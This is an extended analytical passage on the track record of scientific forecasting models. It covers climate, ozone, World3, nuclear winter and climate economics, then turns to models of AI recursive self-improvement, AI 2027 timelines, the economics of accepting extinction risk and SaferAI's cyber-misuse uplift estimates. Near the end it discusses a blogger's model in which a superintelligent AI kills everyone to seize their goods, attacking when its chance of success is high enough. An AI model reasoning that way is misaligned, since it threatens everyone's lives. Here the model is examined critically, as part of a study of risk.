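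The rise from 10 to 14 overstates the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect forecast and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69 both on temperature alone and after allowing for forcing. Scientists know past forcing only roughly, which makes the test that allows for forcing easier to pass. One projection from 1970 passed it with a skill score that could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

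Some early forecasts were also right for the wrong reasons. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made their warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 on temperature because these errors largely cancelled, but only 0.41 on the physics. Judged on temperature alone, it would have seemed one of the best models in the collection.

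James Hansen presented the most famous projection, made by his group at NASA, to the US Senate in June 1988. The model, described in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988), divided the globe into cells of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude; cells at the equator were about the size of Egypt. The group first simulated 100 years without changing the atmosphere, to see how much the temperature varied by itself, and then ran three scenarios. Emissions kept accelerating in Scenario A, levelled off in Scenario B and fell drastically by 2000 in Scenario C.

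Ten years later Pat Michaels, a climatologist who opposed Hansen, called the forecast an "astounding failure". In a passage reprinted by Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, he compared a predicted rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997 with a measured rise of 0.11°C. The predicted figure came from Scenario A, but Hansen had called Scenario B the most plausible in both the 1988 paper and his 1987 testimony (quoted in Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988*, 2008). Michaels had some excuse, because Hansen's 1988 testimony described Scenario A as business as usual. Still, a fair critic would have shown all three scenarios, and nine years is a short time for telling a trend from natural variation.

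Scenario B also overestimated the warming between 1988 and 2017, by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model also seems to have responded to forcing roughly a fifth too strongly. Part of that excess arises because the model's figures are air temperatures, while the measurements use water temperatures at sea. Uncertainty about the real forcing is wide enough to account for the rest, so Hausfather and colleagues consider the model's physics consistent with observations.

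John Christy, another sceptical climatologist, concluded that Hansen's old NASA model was considerably more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real atmosphere. He was probably right about the long run, since doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the model by 4.2°C and most later estimates are nearer 3°C. A 30-year record is a poor test of that figure because the ocean has not finished warming by then, so models with quite different final temperatures still show similar warming. On their blog, RealClimate (2019), the researchers behind the 2020 study acknowledged that the climate's sensitivity remains a real source of uncertainty about future warming.

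Hansen's scenarios were wrong mostly about methane and halocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators. *James Hansen’s 1988 climate predictions have proved to be remarkably accurate*, a 2018 blog post, attributes the lower-than-projected forcing to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out CFCs. His forecast was therefore too warm partly because governments had acted on a different warning, about ozone depletion.

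### The ozone models and the hole they missed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they leave the can. These gases hardly react with anything and don't dissolve in rain, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

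Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can repeat the cycle and destroy thousands of ozone molecules. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Molina and Rowland predicted an ozone loss of 7% to 13% over a hundred years. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans.

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recalculated the eventual loss almost every year, always assuming that the world would keep emitting the two main CFCs at the 1974 rate. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of an international assessment from 1985, set out the results:

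| Year of calculation | 1975 | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of ozone | 14% | 7% | 19% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

The emissions never changed, so the swings came from the chemistry, mostly from new laboratory measurements of reactions involving hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid, which does not destroy ozone, and it also locks up nitrogen dioxide. More hydroxyl in the model therefore meant more damage from CFCs and less from the nitrogen oxides in aircraft exhaust, so the predicted effect of a large fleet of supersonic aircraft went from a 10% loss of ozone in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978 and back to a 7% loss in 1981.

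By 1984 many people had stopped worrying about ozone loss. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the accepted estimate had fallen to a 2% to 4% loss sometime in the next century, and that the threat had seemed a "non-issue". Critics of the original warning used the swings in the estimates as evidence that the scientists didn't know what they were doing.

The modellers took parameter uncertainty seriously. One team ran its model 329 times, each time picking reaction rates at random from the ranges that laboratories considered possible. For CFC emissions at 1985 rates, the average ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The team then sensibly discarded every run that disagreed with measurements of three gases in the stratosphere. The 125 remaining runs, for emissions at 1980 rates, had an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

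In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by 5% to 30%, depending on the season, between 1957–73 and the early 1980s. One model in that year's assessment gave a loss of 2% to 3% there. Johnston and colleagues had room for only a paragraph on Farman's paper, which they noted "with great interest".

The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of particles. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explains that most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that don't harm ozone, hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and about half the ozone overhead disappears.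 Aircraft measurements there in 1987 showed about a hundred times more chlorine monoxide (ClO) than reactions between gases alone could explain.

Molina and Rowland wrote in 1974 that essentially nothing was known about such surface reactions. Johnston and colleagues listed the one between hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. They knew it was very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment, and thought it might happen on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. They left it out because nobody had measured it under those conditions, which in a simulation amounts to setting its rate to zero. None of the 329 random runs included it either.

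Molina and Rowland expected the chlorine cycle to destroy ozone high in the stratosphere, and by the late 1990s about 10% of the ozone at 40 kilometres had gone, as the gas-phase models predicted. They were right that CFCs destroy ozone but wrong about where and how soon the worst damage would happen. A government that had treated the 1984 estimate as an upper limit would have badly underestimated the loss.

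### *The Limits to Growth*

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to simulate the whole world economy in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of academics, officials and business people. Their model, World3, tracks population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In the model, extraction takes a growing share of the world's capital as mines and oil wells run down, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories and farm machinery. In the book's "standard run", industry and then population collapse during the twenty-first century.

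World3 starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, that supply lasts about 71 years, and doubling it adds only 21 more. Doubling the resources in World3 also failed to prevent a collapse, because pollution from the larger economy then caused one.

By the same arithmetic, the supply lasts much longer if technology also improves exponentially. If better mining, recycling and design reduce the resources needed for each unit of output by 2% a year, use grows by only about 1% a year and the supply lasts 125 years. If the improvement is 4% a year, use shrinks by about 1% a year and the supply never runs out, because total use never exceeds 100 years' worth at the initial rate.

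Researchers at the University of Sussex took this approach in a 1973 book that appeared in the United States as *Models of Doom*. They reran the MIT models with steady improvements of 1% or 2% a year in available resources and pollution control, and found that this postponed the collapse indefinitely. The MIT team had also tried better technology, but mostly as a single jump, such as cutting the pollution from each unit of output to a quarter, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. The main question was therefore whether technology could keep improving for a century at an affordable cost, and World3 couldn't be used to answer it because users had to enter the answer as an assumption.

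In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), the Yale economist William Nordhaus made a more basic criticism of World2, the Jay Forrester model from which the MIT team had developed World3. Nordhaus counted 43 variables and wrote that Forrester had drawn none of the relationships between them from data. The model also had no prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested single relationships against data in which many other things were changing at once. This reasonably answers some of his comparisons, but it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

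In 2008 Graham Turner, at Australia's national science agency, compared the book's scenarios with thirty years of data and found that events had followed the standard run quite closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, an analyst at the accounting firm KPMG, found a better fit with two other scenarios, one that assumed twice the resources and one that assumed very rapid technical progress. The first ends in collapse and the second in a mild decline, and she could not yet tell from the data which fit better.

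These comparisons only weakly support the warning, because population and industry grew for decades in all of these scenarios. Anyone who had simply extended the trends of 1970 would also have done well. The scenarios differ most in their turning points. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall around 2015, but United Nations figures show that manufacturing output per person was higher in 2023 than in 2015. This counts against the standard run, but not against the version with twice the resources, in which the fall comes later.

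### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists published simulations of the weather after a nuclear war. They argued that burning cities would send up enough smoke to block most sunlight. For wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures in their model fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could have a large effect if the bombs fell on cities.

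Their model was a single column of air over land, with no winds to carry in warmth from the oceans, and the scientists acknowledged that coasts would cool less. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had run a three-dimensional model with oceans and seasons and found a much milder cooling, nicknamed "nuclear autumn". They thought the worst conclusions of 1983 had become extremely unlikely, though a summer that cold could still ruin harvests and starve far more people than the bombs had killed.

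The estimates later rose again. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model in which sunlight heats the smoke and lifts it into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. In their simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, the global average temperature fell by 7°C to 8°C and stayed low for years. Observations support part of this mechanism. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun warmed it. In 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt farming in much of Asia, but it stayed low and did not cause that disruption.

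Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Modellers estimate this by multiplying five numbers: the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot from each kilogram of burned fuel and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the product would more typically be wrong by a factor of about five. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the global climate much. Robock's group objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel, and the Los Alamos group stood by its result.

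Congress asked the US National Academies to review the question, and their committee reported in 2025. The committee followed the chain from the choice of weapons through fires, smoke and climate to crops and society, but ran no new simulations. It found large gaps in the data, especially on what would burn in a modern city and how high the smoke would rise. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios to find out why their results differ. Scientists test the climate models against observed weather and volcanic eruptions, but after four decades they still have very few measurements of burning cities.

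### Pindyck's objection to climate economics

Nordhaus later built his own simulation, DICE, which links a simple climate model to a model of the world economy. Economists use such integrated assessment models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the total harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked these models much as Nordhaus had attacked Forrester's. He argued in "Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?" that their key inputs are arbitrary and that their precise outputs give a false impression of knowledge.

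One such input is the discount rate, the percentage by which a future harm counts for less with each year of delay. A trillion dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $226 billion today at a rate of 1.5% a year and about $20 billion at 4%. Economists can't settle on the right rate by measurement alone, because they disagree partly about ethical questions, such as how much we owe to people who aren't born yet.

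Pindyck objected even more strongly to the damage function, the formula that turns degrees of warming into lost income. In one version of DICE, warming of 2.5°C costs about 1.5% of the world's income and 6°C costs about 8%. The economist Martin Weitzman added a term that raises the loss at 2.5°C to only 1.7% but the loss at 6°C to 50%. Nobody has seen a modern economy at 6°C of warming, so we can't use data from the present climate to determine which formula is right. Yet the case for drastic action depends heavily on what happens at such temperatures. Pindyck concluded that we can learn nothing from the models about catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem.

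Other economists defended the models in a 2017 exchange with Pindyck. John Weyant of Stanford pointed out that people also use them to compare policies and to find out which assumptions matter, neither of which requires believing any particular output. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock answered that American regulators need some figure because they have to weigh the benefits of cutting emissions against the costs. An agency that refuses to use a model will still end up with a number, possibly zero. Metcalf and Stock wanted better damage functions, based on newer research into how heat affects harvests, health and work.

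In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency updated its estimate of the social cost of carbon, replacing guesses with evidence where it could. The result still depended heavily on the discount rate. It was $190 a tonne at a rate of 2%, but $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Both sides of the debate could claim support from these figures.

Pindyck was right about the precision. He proposed relying more on experts' judgement of the chance of a catastrophe, but by Epstein's argument those experts also use models, usually unstated ones. Pindyck could criticise Nordhaus's model because Nordhaus had published it.

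### What the better records had in common

The climate and ozone modellers had laboratory measurements for many of their inputs, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light and how fast chlorine reacts with ozone. Their theory was also sound, since energy has to balance in any climate, whatever people do. But Forrester had to invent a curve for how crowding affects the birth rate, and economists have no tested law for how a society copes with 6°C of warming. Simulations of AI development use good data on computing power, but they also lack a tested theory of how research speeds up when machines do it.

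Climate modellers also made public forecasts that could be tested before the end of the century. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, Hansen's group used its climate model to forecast that the volcano's haze would cool the planet by about half a degree. The group published the forecast in January 1992, and by the end of that year the Earth had cooled by roughly that much. This tested the model's response to a sudden change within eighteen months of the eruption.

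The ozone modellers also had measured inputs and good theory, but they did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole. Farman's team found it because British scientists had been measuring ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged ozone. The loss grew over several years and the ozone partly recovered each summer, so chemists had time to find the reaction missing from the models while the damage was still limited.

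## Equations for AI progress and its economic stakes

Evan Hubinger expects superintelligence to come from AI systems that do the research needed to build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI once it can build its next version without their help. Economists can estimate how fast this process would run using their long-standing equations for research that builds on earlier research. Some have also assumed the danger is real and asked how much of it a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

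### When AI does the research on AI

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms for training AI. If a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power, A has doubled. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

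dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^c

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent c is the return to extra labour. If c is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent b measures how much harder research gets as people use up the easy ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^c ÷ A^b

If b is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows down as A rises. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that their labour grows in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, we can replace L with A:

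growth rate of A = A^(c−b)

Growth accelerates only if c is greater than b. If they are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate, and if c is smaller, growth slows even though machines do all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them.

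Small differences between c and b have a large effect. If c exceeds b by 0.15, each doubling of A takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 0.9 years and the third 0.81, and infinitely many doublings fit into about ten years. Nothing physical can grow like that, so some part of the equation must stop being true before then, but we can't tell from the equation when.

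### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Researchers can estimate c/b without knowing c or b separately. When A grows at a steady rate, L^c and A^b must grow equally fast, so c/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that A has tripled each year. AI companies' staff and their computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so c/b is about 1.

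That would put AI on the boundary if research effort grew in proportion to A. So far it hasn't, because AI mostly helps human researchers rather than replacing them. The economists ask how much extra research a company gets from a slightly better model. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, one more point on the index takes about 15% more computing power, or the same gain in A. With c/b at 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

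The economists estimate that the actual figure is at most about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point when spread over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The economists think that "four times" is very likely an overestimate, and that even if it were true, it would overstate the effect on research, because experiments need computing power as well as people.

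They call the calculation very rough, and its conclusion is easy to reverse. They list published estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithms that range from 1.5 times to 10 times. At 10 times, c/b would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below their 9%. At 1.5 times, the threshold would be 42%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain over those points would be 19% a point. "Not yet" is still the best reading of the evidence, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

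Only the AI companies have most of the missing numbers, such as the share of their research budgets spent on running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than it was when c/b was estimated at 1. If A has not sped up to match, the true ratio is lower and the threshold is higher.

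Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that part ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls to 55% of its original level, and no further improvement to that part can push it below 50%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Some algorithms also help only at a larger scale, so a shortage of chips could hold back progress however good the ideas are. And AI might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but slowly at everything else.

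Progress can also be fast without such a loop, because companies can spend their growing revenue on more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder, and adds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies share their improvements, the feedback can become self-amplifying across the industry even if it hasn't within any single company. The pace of progress in a given year is therefore poor evidence of whether the loop has become self-amplifying.

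In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of the economists said they study the loop to forecast how capable AI will become. Their equations address only that part of Hubinger's warning. A strong loop would leave less time to make AI safe, but none of their variables represents what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

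In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. They supported it with a simulation of when AI would outdo the best programmers. Its main inputs include the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the time it takes for that length to double. The doubling time stays the same in some simulated futures, while in others each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as it would if c exceeded b by 0.15.

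In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The critique mainly targeted the accelerating curve, which titotal thought lacked justification.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks, the first doubling takes five months, and AI must manage month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) to replace the best programmers. It would reach that level in 47 months on the steady curve and 31 on the accelerating one. If AI could do only one-second tasks today, it would need 96 months on the steady curve but only 43 on the accelerating one. On the accelerating curve, overestimating today's AI by a factor of 900 would therefore make the forecast only about a year too early.

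It is hard to tell from past data which curve is right. In this example, after 20 months task length has grown 16-fold on the steady curve and about 29-fold on the accelerating one, a gap that a few noisy measurements could hide. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a reply to titotal, attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model should match past data, and argues that titotal is too strict in several places.

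Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, released a new version of the model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared. It dealt with some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied. The authors conceded that the model was imperfect but defended it as the "least bad" one available. They also argued that publishing it had allowed people like titotal to find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer tried the code before the critique and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but didn't notice many of the other problems.

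titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model. The authors thought 2027 was a plausible date, but none of them thought it was the median. To show that a date is plausible, a modeller needs only a curve that nobody can rule out yet. But someone deciding whether to leave university or spend their savings needs to know how likely the date is, and estimating that requires a good reason to prefer one curve to another.

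### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model Cunningham and colleagues adapted, has also asked when people should stop using AI that might kill them. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g each year, and each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everybody. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

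δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose, and they should stop when v reaches 10. Jones first assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Under that assumption, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, the risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, so people should never use the AI.

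Doubling δ changes the answer from 40 years to none, and Jones writes that both values are "completely made up". The model is useful for showing a decision-maker why the size of the risk matters, but it provides no reason to believe either value.

The answer also depends on how much people gain from becoming richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if the coefficient is 1, but if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. With a coefficient of 2 and δ at 1%, people should use the AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

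In a second model Jones assumes that the danger comes all at once, when people first use the AI, and calculates the largest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once risk aversion is 2 or more, longer lives make far more difference than infinite wealth, because they don't run into the ceiling that limits the value of extra wealth. Two people with a coefficient of 2 who both put the chance of extinction at 10% can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI because they disagree about what it will do for medicine. Someone who expects AI only to make people richer should oppose it, while someone who expects it to halve death rates as well should accept it.

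Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* tries to calculate how long a pause should last. In August 2025 its author announced that, because of an error, the code had not always found the best length. In the corrected version, a pause is best for some values of the inputs.

### A formula for P(doom)

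Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go a step further back and write a formula for the risk itself. They define p₁ as the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over decision-making from people, p₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ that its goals begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

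With all four at 50%, P(doom) is about 19%. Like Carlsmith's, the formula is a short chain that needs evidence for each step, but it has two endings. Growiec and Prettner offer no such evidence. They choose values that roughly reproduce the public estimates of people such as Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. The formula can't support the estimates because the economists chose its values to match them.

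They then calculate how much risk a government acting for everyone should accept. In their main example, AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, risk aversion is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3% a year. The largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is then 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.) This limit rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

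The same government that would refuse a 0.3% risk of extinction today would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. Both choices follow from the same assumptions. At that discount rate, everything after year 196 counts for only about 0.28% of the total.

Much of Growiec and Prettner's caution about immediate extinction comes from their assumption that life at a minimum level of consumption is worth no more than being dead. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put it at about a dollar a year, too little for anyone to live on. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Using Jones's figure in their equations raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

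Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may well be right, since even a risk worth taking is usually worth reducing. But someone who put the risk at 5% would have to reject AI altogether using Growiec and Prettner's valuation of life and could accept it using Jones's, so the valuation needs at least as much scrutiny as P(doom).

### A superintelligent trader

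Growiec and Prettner also model how an AI could cause extinction once it is in charge. For example, an AI that maximises some good people don't need diverts all energy and materials to making it, and people die. A blogger who took up Cowen's challenge asked whether an AI would attack at all. The blogger's model, meant for economists who doubt the risk, starts from a textbook economy in which people own goods and trade them at market prices. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everybody else and take what they own before trading starts.

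The blogger shows that the AI can never do better by sparing people. If it owns 10 of the economy's 100 units of goods, it can trade them for 10 units' worth of goods it finds more useful, but killing everyone gets it all 100. It is indifferent only if it would get everything it wanted without killing anyone. The blogger admits that adding the option to kill everyone feels almost like cheating, and offers the model to make sceptics say which assumption they reject.

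Several of the model's assumptions are open to dispute. People in this economy produce nothing, so the AI loses nothing by killing them. If they could make things more cheaply than the AI could, it might do better by keeping them alive and trading with them. The AI also wants more of every good and has no concern for people, and alignment researchers are trying to prevent AIs from having such goals.

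The most important assumption is that the attack always works. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that the AI loses everything if it fails. If the AI values every unit equally, it attacks when q × 100 is greater than 10, or q is above 10%. If the value it gets is the square root of the number of units, it attacks only when q is above about 32%. The blogger's model sets q at 100%, so it assumes extinction rather than proving it. Gary Marcus, who complained that nobody had explained how machines would kill everyone, could accept the whole proof and still put q close to zero.

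## Risk models for the misuse of AI

Risk models for the misuse of AI can draw on a long record of attacks by humans, whereas no record exists of attacks by a superintelligent AI. For example, police forces, insurers and security firms keep an incomplete count of what computer break-ins cost. An expert who warns that AI will help criminals can start from the harm they already do and estimate how much AI would add.

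A risk model of this kind usually multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modeller estimates each of the four factors twice, once for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI and once for a world in which they do. The "uplift" is the product of the factors with AI divided by the product without it. An AI system that doubled all four factors would multiply the damage by 16.

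AI companies mostly measure what their systems can do, and add safeguards when a test score passes some threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a score is only an input to a risk model. A high score on a hacking test doesn't establish who would use the system, against whom, or how much harm the victims would suffer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the whole path from an AI system's abilities to the harm for six kinds of catastrophe, but without numbers. Chin's diagrams show where somebody might intervene, but not which intervention would help most.

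### Six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure that does produce numbers. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

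1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a target and a method. Even coarse lists of these can give 560 combinations, so the team picked nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and split the chance of success into stages. The team took its stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do under 14 headings.
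3. Estimate every factor without AI, using records of past attacks, and ask a security specialist to review the figures.
4. Pick a measure of AI ability for each factor. The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
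6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread.

In the last step, the computer draws all the values in a run from the same expert. This avoids mixing different experts' answers, which can distort a simulation like Bates's.

An attack in these models succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of a chain of conditional probabilities, as with Carlsmith's premises. Murray and colleagues had to decide how finely to divide the chain. Experts find narrow stages easier to estimate, and modellers can match them to particular benchmarks. But an expert asked whether a spy agency will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such agencies, whereas a list of specific ways in will leave some out. A leak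 term is a standard way to allow for unlisted routes, but the team set it to zero for simplicity, so their models give those routes no probability. Readers of Fischhoff's incomplete fault trees also underestimated the missing branches, though they gave them some probability.

The team also tested its review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a specialist. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and the nine unaltered probabilities could still have been wrong. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

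### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues first estimated the effect of the best AI systems of autumn 2025, which could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Access to these systems raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The team also paired some scenarios to see whether AI would let criminals attack larger victims, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for sabotage of infrastructure.

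Most of these results are based on a language model's estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required some 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security specialists. It also gave Claude the ransomware scenario, for comparison. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. If all three figures were 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts did estimate a much larger rise in total risk than Claude did, in places more than ten times as large.

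Two scenarios came out *less* harmful with the AI of 2025: espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. One reason is that the simulated specialists thought current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other is an accident of arithmetic. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the team used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

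Suppose the best guess for the cost of an attack without AI is $2 million, in a range from $1 million to $50 million. The mean is $9.8 million. If an estimator then puts the cost with AI at $3 million, in a range from $1 million to $5 million, the mean falls to $3 million even though the best guess has risen. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which is a good reason to follow Murray and colleagues' advice against using their exact numbers for decisions.

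### How ranges spread through a product

An invented example shows what the simulation does. Suppose a team estimates the following for one kind of fraud:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 750 to 3,000 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 9% | 6% to 13.5% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 to $360,000 |
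| Damage per year | $50 million | $324 million | $18 million to $5.8 billion |

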